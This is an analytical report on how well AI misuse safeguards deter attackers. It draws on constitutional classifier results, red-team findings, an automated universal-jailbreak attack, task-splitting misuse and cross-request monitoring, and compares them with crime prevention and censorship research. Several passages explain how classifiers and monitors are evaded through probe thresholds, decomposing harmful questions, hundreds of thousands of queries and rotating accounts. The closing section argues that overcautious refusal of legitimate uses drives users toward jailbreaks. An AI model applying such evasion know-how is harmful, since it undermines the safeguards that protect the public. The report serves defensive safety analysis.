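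Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement (2025) reported a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. If attempts were independent, an attacker trying different prompts at that rate would need about 16 of them for an even chance of one harmful answer. One answer is far from enough to build a weapon, though, and Sharma and colleagues found that no single way of disguising the requests worked on all ten of their test questions.

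This version used 23.7 percent more computing power than the model alone. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That increase was too small to distinguish from chance, though it was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

False positives are a general problem with layers. If each of three filters wrongly blocks 1 percent of legitimate requests, and they make different mistakes, together they block almost 3 percent. The 2026 version avoids much of this by having its first stage send suspicious exchanges to a second stage instead of refusing them:

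1. A linear probe checks every exchange while the model is writing. Since it reuses numbers that the model has already computed, it costs almost nothing.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5 percent of traffic, the exchange goes to a separate classifier.
3. The classifier reads the request and the answer together, because some answers look harmless until one knows the question.
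4. The system combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

This design loses some of the benefit of layers, because an attacker who fools the probe does not have to get past the classifier as well. The company can compensate by giving the probe a low threshold for flagging, since a false alarm at that stage uses some computing power but does not cause a refusal. The model's refusal training is still a separate obstacle. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic explained that Fable 5's classifiers are separate from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals does not disable them.

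Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, each of which faced a red team with eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
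|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the new system uses less computing power. Anthropic's announcement *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1 percent extra computing power for traffic on Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 percent for the original system. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison. Anthropic's announcement reports a larger drop of 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the 0.38 percent came from the earlier, smaller sample. Even a refusal rate of 0.05 percent would mean a million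 refusals a day at the 2 billion daily queries that OpenAI reportedly handled in 2025.

The evidence that the newest system is harder to break is weaker than it appears from the table. If the system were no better than the first generation, the red team would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards between some tests.

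The red team did not find a universal jailbreak for the newest system, but people with more skill and time have broken related ones. Experts outside the reward program used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version with two successive classifiers. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* announced an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The announcement does not specify which generation of Anthropic's classifiers the institute attacked. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Running it cost only about $330 against Anthropic's classifiers and $210 against OpenAI's.

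Jailbreaks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks of the kind that had exposed weaknesses in the first generation of classifiers, the model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. Such errors would probably hinder a persistent novice more than an expert.

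### Harm spread over many requests

The institute's attack cost little but needed 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's. A classifier that evaluates each exchange separately cannot detect this pattern, but monitoring across requests would reveal a very large number of near-identical failures. The institute recommends such monitoring and expects that repeated flags would get an ordinary account banned, though its own accounts for the OpenAI test were exempt from bans. If a company closed each account after 1,000 such queries, an attacker would need 660 accounts to repeat the attack on Anthropic's classifiers.

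Someone with a harmful project may send far fewer requests, all of which look innocent. After a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, investigators found that he had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. No filter should block that question, and a more accurate filter would not help, because the requests are harmful only in combination.

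In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested how much attackers gain by splitting up a task. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refused and that a weak open-weight model could not answer. GPT-5 refused nearly all of them when asked directly and answered about 1 percent correctly. When an attacker with the weak model split each question into several innocuous ones for GPT-5, the two models together got about half right, while guessing would get a quarter. The gain depends on what the attacker already has. GPT-5's help added nothing when the attacker had Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open-weight model that answered 73 percent of the questions by itself.

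Brown and colleagues then tried to detect these attacks. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An existing filter that judged one request at a time scored 0.60, and training it on examples of the attack raised this to 0.76. They also built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and has a language model read them together. A monitor that kept only the latest requests would miss an attack that was carried out slowly or buried among unrelated questions. Reading the suspicious requests together raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86, but raised the small trained filter's score only from 0.76 to 0.79.

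Even at 0.86, the monitor makes many mistakes. When the researchers set it to catch 90 percent of harmful users, and one in 100 of those users' requests was harmful, 87 percent of the users it flagged were innocent. (The paper calls this the false positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were wrong.) The test was difficult because the harmless users were also asking about sensitive biology, but real traffic is harder in another way because attackers are extremely rare. Among 100,000 users with one attacker, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest users would flag about 1,000 of them. A flag like this is therefore a good reason to look more closely or check the user's identity, but a poor reason to ban them automatically.

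The monitor also has to link requests from the same person. Brown and colleagues note that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts, but that each new account takes effort and may need a different payment method, and that the switching can look suspicious. Identity checks add to that effort, so they make both monitoring and limits on retries more effective.

### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

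Refusal training mainly stops casual adversaries. The UK AI Security Institute found it much easier to develop jailbreaks that get past a model's own refusals than ones that get past the classifiers around it, so refusal training alone does little to stop a persistent attacker.

Classifiers also stop many casual adversaries, including those who have copied a well-known jailbreak. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its first-generation classifiers for a week in 2025, only 339 of 13,960 users got past the first of eight questions, and four got past all eight. Those 339 averaged nearly 900 chats, while everyone else averaged about 40. Persistence probably explains part of their success, although people who passed the first question also had more reason to continue.

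A determined adversary only has to find a universal jailbreak once to keep getting past a classifier until the company repairs the weakness. Anthropic's plan for its safeguards in 2025 therefore included both classifiers that block requests as they arrive and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks offline.

Monitoring, bans and identity checks do the most to make repeated attempts harder, because an attacker has to deal with them again after every few failures. They are much less effective against someone like Zhang's radicalized microbiologist, who might need only a few specialized answers from one verified account.

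## Evidence from computer security and crime prevention

Someone who keeps opening new accounts to retry a blocked request behaves much like an email hijacker or a thief who tries one parked car after another. Researchers have measured how real offenders of these kinds respond to friction, sometimes with very large samples.

### Login challenges at Google

When a sign-in to a Google account looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new country, Google asks for more proof even if the password is correct. The owner might have to tap "yes" on their phone, type in a code from a text message or answer a question about the account. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, measured how often hijackers got past these challenges in early 2018. They compared three groups:

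- **Automated bots** try leaked or guessed passwords on millions of accounts. The sample contained 300,000 challenges.
- **Bulk phishers** trick large numbers of people into giving away their passwords. The sample contained 50,867 challenges.
- **Targeted attackers** want to get into a particular person's account. The sample contained only 453 challenges, on 214 accounts.

The table gives the share of challenges that stopped the hijacker, with the margin of error where it is wide.

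| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "yes" on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Enter a code from a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Name the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% (±26) |
| Name the registered phone number | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| Name the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% | Too few cases |

Targeted attackers got past the text-message code 24 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for bulk phishers. Doerfler and colleagues think the targeted attackers probably had better tools and more time to spend on each victim. Bots never got past it, as Herley's economics of scalable attacks would predict, because access to a separate phone for every account would cost far more than most accounts are worth. Bot operators spend almost nothing on any one account, so a small obstacle is enough to make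 them move on, even though they may be very persistent and some have probably been in business for years.

The questions about phone numbers and locations did little against phishers, who could ask their victims for the answers. Security questions stopped 93 percent of phishing attempts, but largely because the victims had forgotten the answers themselves. Account owners who tried to answer security questions also got them wrong about a fifth of the time.

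Targeted attackers also kept trying. Their successful attacks involved up to nine challenges, and some attackers who failed faced as many as twelve before giving up. Google makes retrying harder by not letting a hijacker who fails a challenge choose one from a weaker class.

The challenges were a nuisance for honest users too. In an experiment on people signing in from familiar devices, only 35 percent passed the phone prompt and 45 percent the text-message code, although a button that let them skip the test after five seconds lowered these figures. More than 97 percent of users got into their accounts within a short time. People signing in from an unfamiliar device presumably had more reason to persevere, and 23 percent of them abandoned the phone prompt, compared with 44 percent on familiar devices. Honest users' persistence therefore also depends on their motivation, which is another reason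 for an AI company not to treat every retry as suspicious.

The comparison between attackers has some weaknesses. Google could study only the hijackers that it or its intelligence sources had identified, so the most skillful may be missing. Some bots may have only been checking whether passwords worked, not trying to pass the challenge, which would make bots look less capable than they are. Google also chose each challenge based on what the account owner had registered, so the table's rows cover different kinds of owner. Still, the gap between bulk and targeted attacks on text-message codes is much wider than the margin of error.

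### Engine immobilizers and car theft

An engine immobilizer is an electronic device that keeps a car from starting unless its own key is present. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. Because the rule applied to a car based on when it was built, regardless of its theft risk, it created a natural experiment. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used data on thefts in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008 to compare theft rates for 24 car models built before and after the device became standard. The comparison adjusted for the age of the car and for nationwide changes in theft from year to year.

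*The engine immobiliser* (2016) estimates that immobilisers reduced car theft by 40 percent, after allowing for thefts that shifted to cars without one. Fitting one cost about €50 per car, and preventing a single theft required fitting 34 cars, so each prevented theft cost about €1,700. The 2013 working paper version cites an estimate of about €6,600 for the average social cost of a vehicle theft.

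The working paper also compares classes of car. It treats changes in logarithms as percentages, which exaggerates large reductions, so this report converts its figures. Thefts fell by about half for the two cheapest classes and by a little under 30 percent for mid-priced cars. For executive cars, which had the highest theft rates beforehand, the estimated fall was 15 percent, too small to distinguish from no effect. Police investigators similarly said that the device mainly deterred people who wanted a joyride or a way home after a night out, and that professionals who stole cars to sell were harder to deter.

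Older cars without the device became more attractive to thieves. Thefts of these cars rose by about 30 percent, according to the working paper's estimate converted in the same way, though the margin of error just includes zero. Van Ours and Vollaard found no sign that thieves had moved to motorcycles, since motorcycle theft fell throughout the period.

Some thieves got around the immobilizer by stealing keys from homes, restaurants and changing rooms, or by hauling cars away on trucks. About ten years after the device appeared, thieves with technical knowledge learned to defeat its electronics. Van Ours and Vollaard had only anecdotal evidence on how many offenders changed their methods, but it suggested that most did not.

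Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, thinks the Dutch estimate is too low. Around a fifth of new Dutch cars already had immobilizers by 1995, when the data begin, and the sample left out sports and luxury cars, which thieves often targeted. The estimate of displacement also comes from a period when thieves could still find plenty of unprotected cars. Twenty years after immobilizers appeared, almost 90 percent of cars on Dutch roads had one, so thieves had far fewer easy alternatives.

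Farrell's own evidence comes from the United States, where General Motors began fitting immobilizers to its most stolen models in 1986. Thefts of new cars of these models fell from 9.5 per 1,000 a year in 1983–88 to 2.1 in 1992–95, while the rate for similar cars without the device only went from 4.5 to 4.3. The tendency of unusually high theft rates to fall back toward the average can hardly explain the drop, because the protected cars ended up with about half the rate of the others. Theft rates for Chryslers and Hondas rose in the same years, probably because some thieves switched to them.

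Farrell goes further and concludes that immobilizers caused all of the American decline in car theft, which was about 80 percent over three decades. This is harder to establish, because so much else changed in that time. British government researchers credited immobilizers with only about half of the decline in their country, a figure that Farrell disputes. According to Russell Webster's summary of one of their reports, immobilizers had a limited effect at first because thieves switched to older cars, and theft fell sharply once most cars had the device.

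### When a theft technique went viral

The United States never required immobilizers, and Hyundai and Kia were slow to fit them. Only 26 percent of their 2015 model lines had one as standard, compared with 96 percent of other manufacturers' lines. Teenagers in Milwaukee learned an easy way to steal the unprotected cars and filmed themselves doing it. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyzes insurance claims, estimated that Hyundai and Kia theft claims in Wisconsin were over 30 times higher in 2021 than in 2019. Elsewhere the technique was fairly obscure until June 2022, when the videos suddenly became popular across the country.

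Rollins (2024), in *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, compared thefts of Hyundais and Kias with thefts of other cars in 60 large cities. The study excluded Milwaukee, Los Angeles and Denver because thieves there had apparently learned the technique before the videos spread. In the average city, monthly thefts of the two makes rose from about 10 to 75, for a total of roughly 64,000 additional thefts over 15 months. This increase is not far from the one in the invented example of a published jailbreak, where casual successes rose about twelvefold.

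The new thieves seem to have been mostly young and not motivated by money. People in cities with many Facebook friendships with the Milwaukee area were more likely to see the videos, and Rollins compared these cities with ones that had fewer such friendships. After June 2022, arrests for vehicle theft among 18- to 25-year-olds rose by 33 percent more in the well-connected cities. The difference was 13 percent for people aged 26 to 30, and there was none for those aged 31 to 35. These age groups had similar arrest rates before then. Other crimes, apart from vandalism, barely changed, so existing criminals had probably not just switched to stealing cars. Casual thieves can still do serious harm. The US road safety regulator counted at least 14 crashes and eight deaths linked to the trend (Fortune, 2023).

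Another report in Fortune (2023) quoted criminologists who warned against blaming teenagers for too much of the rise in car theft, which had begun during the pandemic. Rollins accounts for most of that general rise by comparing thefts with those of other makes. A more serious problem in applying the result to AI is that the videos both taught a technique and offered a chance of online fame. Rollins cannot separate the two effects but suspects that attention was the main incentive, so a jailbreak posted without such a challenge might tempt fewer people.

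Hyundai and Kia began offering a software fix in February 2023, eight months after the videos became popular. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) found 46 percent fewer theft claims for cars with the fix than for eligible cars without it, after adjusting for the model, the driver and the state. But vandalism claims were 50 percent higher for cars with the fix, possibly because thieves broke in and damaged the car before finding that they could not start it. Theft claims also fell for cars without the fix, perhaps because some thieves had stopped targeting the two makes. Owners chose whether to get the fix, so some of the difference in theft claims may be because careful owners were more likely to get it. By the end of 2024, only 41 percent of the eligible Hyundais had the fix.

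### Drug precursors and organized producers

Illegal drug production involves more professionals than joyriding does, and they have more to lose by giving up. In 1995, the US government shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the precursors, or starting chemicals, for the country's methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs*, a 2009 paper by the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, examines what followed, using mostly Californian records.

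The disruption tripled the price of methamphetamine and cut its purity from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and admissions for treatment fell by 35 percent. But other suppliers made up the shortfall. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions had nearly returned to theirs within 18 months. If hospital admissions rose back at a steady rate, the operation still prevented about as many as would normally occur in four and a half months.

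The government had cut off two big suppliers rather than making each small producer's work a little harder. Later American laws did make it harder for individuals to buy medicines that contained precursors. Over the following years, small domestic laboratories became less important and Mexican trafficking organizations came to supply most of the market. The Czech Republic had a similar experience, although its market had long depended on small-scale producers. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that regulation there coincided with more involvement by organized crime and foreign nationals, with no clear benefit to public health. It is not certain that the controls caused the change in either country, since large producers may have been expanding anyway.

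*Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* lists a few other interruptions to drug supply, including American precursor controls in 1989 and 2006 that affected cocaine, and notes that all of them were temporary. A temporary disruption can still help if defenders use the time. Demand for methamphetamine remained when supply recovered, but an AI company that delays a well-funded group by a year may be able to repair the weakness the group was exploiting.

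### Medicine packs and impulsive acts

Friction can work very well when the intention behind an act is short-lived. In 1998, Britain limited the pack size of a common medicine sold in shops to prevent suicides. Keith Hawton and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2013 that England and Wales had about 765 fewer deaths from poisoning with this medicine over the following 11 years than the earlier trend predicted, a reduction of 43 percent. The result hardly changed when they allowed for the trend in suicides overall, so people do not seem to have simply turned to other methods.

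People could still get the medicine under the limit, but a person in a crisis had less of it at hand, and many such crises pass. There was no comparison country without the limit, so something else may have contributed to the fall. The parallel with AI misuse is also loose, because a person in despair and a person who wants to hurt a colleague have little in common apart from an impulse that may fade. It applies best to impulsive users, who may no longer want the answer the next day.

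### How much crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists call it target displacement when a blocked car thief picks an older car, tactical displacement when the thief steals the key first, and crime-type displacement when the thief takes up burglary instead. If all blocked offenders did one of these, friction would only change who suffered or how.

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved. It had moved in 26 percent of them, and in 27 percent crime also fell among targets that the measure did not cover. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the amount of crime prevented in one area with the amount displaced nearby, and the amount displaced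 was usually smaller.

The 26 percent is a share of observations, not crimes, so it does not mean that a quarter of blocked offenses happened elsewhere. The figure could also be too low, because researchers can count burglaries in the next street fairly easily but are unlikely to notice a burglar who has moved to another city or taken up online fraud. An evaluation that ended after a year would also have missed the car thieves who took ten years to defeat the immobilizer.

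A later review by the criminologist Rick Brown (2015), quoted by Farrell, covered only immobilizers. Fifteen of its 16 studies found that they reduced vehicle theft. The reductions were mostly larger for temporary thefts, in which the owner gets the car back, than for permanent ones. Some studies found that some theft shifted to unprotected cars, but the overall fall in theft outweighed this shift.

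Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that displacement is often limited because offenders tend to use an opportunity they already know, and learning another takes time and effort. A teenager who can start one kind of car after watching a video may not know how to steal any other kind. A drug trafficking organization, by contrast, can pay people to find new suppliers.

### Where AI misuse differs

The offenders who stopped most readily had usually invested little in the particular target, while those who adapted had more at stake or better resources. This supports the assumption behind the models of attacker effort that a fixed obstacle prevents many more casual attempts than determined ones. But none of the studies looks at persistent novices separately. The targeted attackers in Google's study were skilled, and most joyriders were not persistent. The Hyundai and Kia thefts come closest, because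 people learned a skill they had lacked, but they needed only a short video to learn it, not months of help.

A technique for stealing cars also spreads more slowly than a jailbreak can. Anyone can copy a video of the technique for free, but each thief still has to find a suitable car, steal it in person and risk arrest. A jailbreak works from any country, and software can repeat it thousands of times. Harmful tasks done entirely on a computer, such as fraud, involve very little of the physical effort that slows car thieves. Someone who wants to build a weapon still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work in addition to copying the jailbreak.

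Software attackers can also practice far more than car thieves. A thief who wants to defeat an immobilizer needs cars to experiment on, and the European device remained effective for about ten years. The UK AI Security Institute developed its automated attack on AI classifiers in months, and running it took hundreds of thousands of queries. But software repairs can also spread quickly. A company that runs its own model can protect every user with one update, while Hyundai's repair had reached fewer than half of the eligible cars after almost two years.

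The most important difference is how much harm one success can do. Nearly all of these studies count incidents. This is sensible for car theft, because a professional thief does not cause thousands of times as much damage as a joyrider. For AI misuse, a count can mislead, as in the invented example of the 50-hour safeguard. At €6,600 per theft, preventing 1.5 million car thefts would be worth about as much as preventing one €10 billion loss, roughly the loss from the computer worm attack that GovAI's experts considered.

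## Evidence from content moderation and censorship

Websites and apps are a closer comparison for AI systems than car theft is, because someone who meets an obstacle online can switch to another website within seconds, while a car thief has to find another car. Several studies have measured what people do when a platform or government makes something online harder to reach. The results differ sharply between newcomers and people with an established habit.

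### Reddit's quarantines

Reddit is a discussion site made up of thousands of user-run communities. When Reddit quarantines a community, it stays open, but its posts no longer appear in search results or recommendations. Anyone who follows a direct link has to click past a warning that the content is highly offensive, which is very little friction for people who already know where to go.

Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, studied two communities that Reddit had quarantined. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist community with over 250,000 subscribers, in September 2018, and r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump community with more than 750,000 subscribers and often racist posts, in June 2019. The researchers compared the six months before each quarantine with the six months after, and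 compared the changes with those in 100 related communities that Reddit had not quarantined.

After Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald, the number of people posting for the first time fell by 80 percent on r/TheRedPill and 58 percent on r/The_Donald. Misogynistic and racist words remained about as common in posts as before. The number of posts rose slightly on r/The_Donald but fell by half on r/TheRedPill, so the total amount of misogyny on r/TheRedPill probably fell by about half too. Reddit had hoped that quarantined communities would reform themselves, but it banned r/The_Donald a year after quarantining it.

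Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no sign that publicity about the quarantines attracted curious visitors. That would have been an example of the Streisand effect, named after the actress Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to keep pictures of her house off the internet made them famous.

When online communities were put behind a warning page and removed from search results, researchers could not tell whether the warning put newcomers off or whether fewer people came across the communities. The difference matters for AI because a person who asks a chatbot for help with a poison has already had the idea. A refusal resembles the warning page, and an AI company has no real equivalent of removing the community from search results.

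The related communities also had 30 to 40 percent fewer first-time posters, on average. Chandrasekharan and colleagues think the quarantines may have caused this too. If something else did, the quarantines were responsible for less of the drop in newcomers. Little other research could settle the question, and *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022) could cite only one earlier study of a quarantine's effects.

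### Communities that moved after a ban

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Most members of r/The_Donald moved in February 2020, when Reddit stopped them from posting. Members of r/Incels, a community of "involuntary celibates" who believed that their looks doomed them to loneliness, moved in November 2017 after a ban. The table lists these moves alongside the quarantines.

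| Community and measure | First-time posters | Posts | Hostile language |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/TheRedPill, quarantine | −80% | −52% | No change |
| r/The_Donald, quarantine | −58% | +4% | No change |
| r/The_Donald, move to own site | −30% | −55% | Increased |
| r/Incels, move to own site | Steep fall | −73% | Mostly no clear change |

Those who moved looked more fanatical on average because the less committed members had stayed behind. In the four months after the move, the average user of the new r/The_Donald site posted 73 times, compared with 37 times on Reddit in the four months before. For r/Incels, the average rose from 20 to 181. To see whether individuals had changed, the researchers tracked usernames that appeared on both the old and new sites, 8,651 for r/The_Donald and 286 for r/Incels. These people had already been far more active than average on Reddit, and they typically posted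 less after the move, by about 43 percent for r/The_Donald and 31 percent for r/Incels.

The tone of the posts is more worrying. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used software to identify toxic (very rude or hateful) posts. They compared users they could match before and after the move from Reddit, and who had written at least one toxic post in each period. Among these users, the toxic share of posts rose by 32 percent for r/The_Donald. The increase for r/Incels was 10 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suggest that r/The_Donald became more toxic because Reddit's moderators no longer restrained its members.

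If the toxic share of posts had risen by 32 percent for everyone on r/The_Donald, the total number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about 40 percent, because posting fell to 45 percent of its earlier level (0.45 × 1.32 = 0.59). Whether this makes other people safer depends on the harm. Abuse of strangers probably rises and falls with the number of posts, but a single member can carry out a violent attack. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues accept that it is unclear how their measures relate to real-world harm.

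They also followed only one new website for each community. Some members may have moved to other forums. After Reddit banned r/Incels, a similar community on Reddit reportedly became popular until Reddit banned it too. The drops in the table may therefore include people who continued elsewhere.

### Warnings about illegal material

A warning can reach people who have just begun looking for something illegal. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* with a honeypot, a fake website that researchers use to observe unwanted behavior. They ran a real fitness site, promoted it to young Australian men, and placed advertisements on it for a fictitious "barely legal" pornography site, a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. The advertisements showed clothed adult models.

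The 419 people who clicked did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers randomly sent 100 of them straight to the site's entry page and showed the others one of four warnings first. Without a warning, 73 percent tried to enter. Among those warned that viewing the material might be illegal and lead to arrest, 48 percent did. That warning stopped about a third of the people who would otherwise have continued, even though they could dismiss it with one click.

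A warning that police could trace visitors worked almost as well. Warnings about harm to viewers or to the women in the pictures seemed to work less well, but the groups of 65 to 100 people were too small to rank the messages with confidence. In the team's second trial, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, a fictitious site offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of crime prevention programs, a written warning reduced the share who tried to enter from 60 to 43 percent.

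Pornhub has used similar warnings on real searches in Britain since February 2021. When a search contains a term associated with child sexual abuse material, the site warns that such material is illegal and refers the user to an anonymous support service. In March 2022, it added reThink, a simple chatbot with prewritten answers. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) examined one year of data, covering about 2.2 million sessions in which a search triggered a warning. Almost 82 percent of these sessions had only one warning. In a few thousand, users continued making such searches however many warnings appeared.

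The chatbot led very few people to seek help. It appeared about 2.8 million times and resulted in 1,656 requests for information and about 68 calls or chats with the support service. The share of searches that triggered a warning fell by a fifth, from 0.10 percent in July 2021 to 0.08 percent in July 2022, but other influences may have contributed.

### Users who vanish from the data

It would be easy to conclude that a single warning stopped 82 percent of these users. But a session with only one warning could belong to someone who:

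- gave up because of the warning;
- would have searched only once anyway;
- meant something innocent by an ambiguous search term;
- came back in a private browsing window, which the site may have counted as a new session;
- reworded the search so that the filter missed it; or
- went to another website.

All six would look the same in Pornhub's records. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that they counted some people more than once and do not know whether users went elsewhere. They also had no data from before the first warnings, so they could not say how many people used to stop after one search.

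The honeypot trials solve part of this problem. In the first one, 27 percent of the people who saw no warning turned back anyway, so the researchers could subtract that share from the rate among people who were warned. But that trial also stopped tracking people at the entry page. Someone who left could have typed the same thing into a search engine a minute later and still counted as a success.

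AI companies face the same difficulty, because a user who closes the chat after a refusal may have lost interest or may have opened a competitor's chatbot. Clymer and colleagues' model of expected harm requires an estimate of how long attackers keep trying. If a company based that estimate on its own records, it would count everyone who switched to another tool as having given up, so the estimate would be too low and the safeguard would seem more effective than it was. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could trace people across websites only because many had kept their usernames, which someone planning a crime has good reason not to do.

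### Free access that few people used

Some governments use friction to censor whole populations, and evidence that this works shows what small obstacles can do on a very large scale. That evidence is no reason to approve of censorship, and blocking news and political discussion is very different from blocking help with a weapon.

China's internet censorship system, the Great Firewall, blocks Google, Facebook and many foreign news sites. People can get around it with a virtual private network, or VPN, which routes their traffic through a computer in another country. In the mid-2010s, VPNs cost no more than about $25 a month and no Chinese law explicitly regulated their use, yet only about 3 percent of the country's internet users regularly bought one.

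In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether more people would read uncensored news if access were free. They gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing an 18-month subscription to one of the best tools for bypassing censorship, which took less than a minute to set up. In their 2018 draft, Chen and Yang report that only 55 percent of the students who received just the subscription ever activated it, despite repeated reminders. When the researchers offered a free video-streaming account in the same way, 86 percent activated it within a week.

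About a quarter of the students who activated the tool stopped using it. Fewer than 5 percent of the rest regularly visited foreign news sites. At most about two in every 100 students with free access therefore became regular readers of those sites (0.55 × 0.73 × 0.05 = 0.02).

Another group of students received the same tool and, for two months, newsletters about foreign news sites, which made little difference. Chen and Yang then offered them four quizzes that paid $2.50 for each correct answer, and the answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students who had activated the tool began to spend an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site, up from almost nothing, and many continued after the payments ended. Chen and Yang conclude that fear of the government was probably not the main obstacle, because such small rewards would hardly have overcome it,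 and that the students had underestimated how much they would value the news.

The firewall, then, was not what kept most of these students from foreign news. It seemed strong partly because few people were trying to get past it. Safeguards on an AI model may similarly appear to stop people who were never very interested in getting past them. Interest can also grow while the obstacle stays the same. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the pandemic led more people to evade censorship because they wanted to follow the crisis closely. A widely reported AI-assisted attack might likewise interest people who had not thought of trying one.

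### The day China blocked Instagram

On September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked the photo-sharing app Instagram. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts described the result in 2018. They used posts tagged with a location in mainland China, so their sample may not represent all users. The number of people in the sample who posted each day fell by nearly half, from about 6,400 to 3,400. Those who kept posting had to evade the firewall.

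Many Instagram users in China seem to have learned how to get around the block within hours. One VPN app went from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China in one day. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reported that users of one forum were at one point posting several new VPN tutorials every minute. The people who kept using Instagram had received more likes and comments than those who stopped, so they probably had more to lose.

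People who got a VPN just to keep using Instagram could also reach everything else the firewall blocked, including political material. On the day China blocked Instagram, about six times as many people as usual joined Twitter from mainland China, where it had been blocked since 2009. They mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but some soon began to mention politics. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the Streisand effect because the block did not make Instagram more popular.

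The effect lasted even though the government made VPNs harder to use over the following months. Among Twitter users who discussed the death of the democracy activist Liu Xiaobo in 2017, the number who had joined in the week after the Instagram block was about three times what ordinary sign-up rates would predict.

The same firewall had already blocked Twitter for five years without any comparable rush to evade it. Before the Instagram block, Hong Kong, where Twitter was freely available, had roughly 65 times as many daily Twitter users per internet user as the mainland. Most people on the mainland had never used Twitter and had Chinese alternatives, so they had little reason to miss it. Reddit's quarantines likewise deterred newcomers from joining communities much more reliably than they changed the behavior of existing members.

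Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect when a block is sudden, when people cannot easily replace what they lost, and when they are unlikely to be punished for evasion. They contrast Instagram with Google, which the Chinese government slowed for years before blocking it completely, perhaps to wean users off it. A slow website can look like a bad connection, and users who don't notice the censorship have less reason to learn how to evade it. When some of the students in Chen and Yang's study noticed that China had blocked *The Economist*, they spent more time reading it.

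### Refusing ordinary AI users

The closest AI counterpart to the Instagram block would be a company suddenly refusing a popular and legitimate use, such as help with biology coursework or computer security. Many honest users would then have a reason to look for a jailbreak or install an open-weight model, either of which could also help with actually dangerous requests. If two million people relied on the blocked use and 1 percent of them looked for a way around the refusals, 20,000 people would be testing jailbreaks and sharing results. One published jailbreak that worked would be enough to help casual adversaries.

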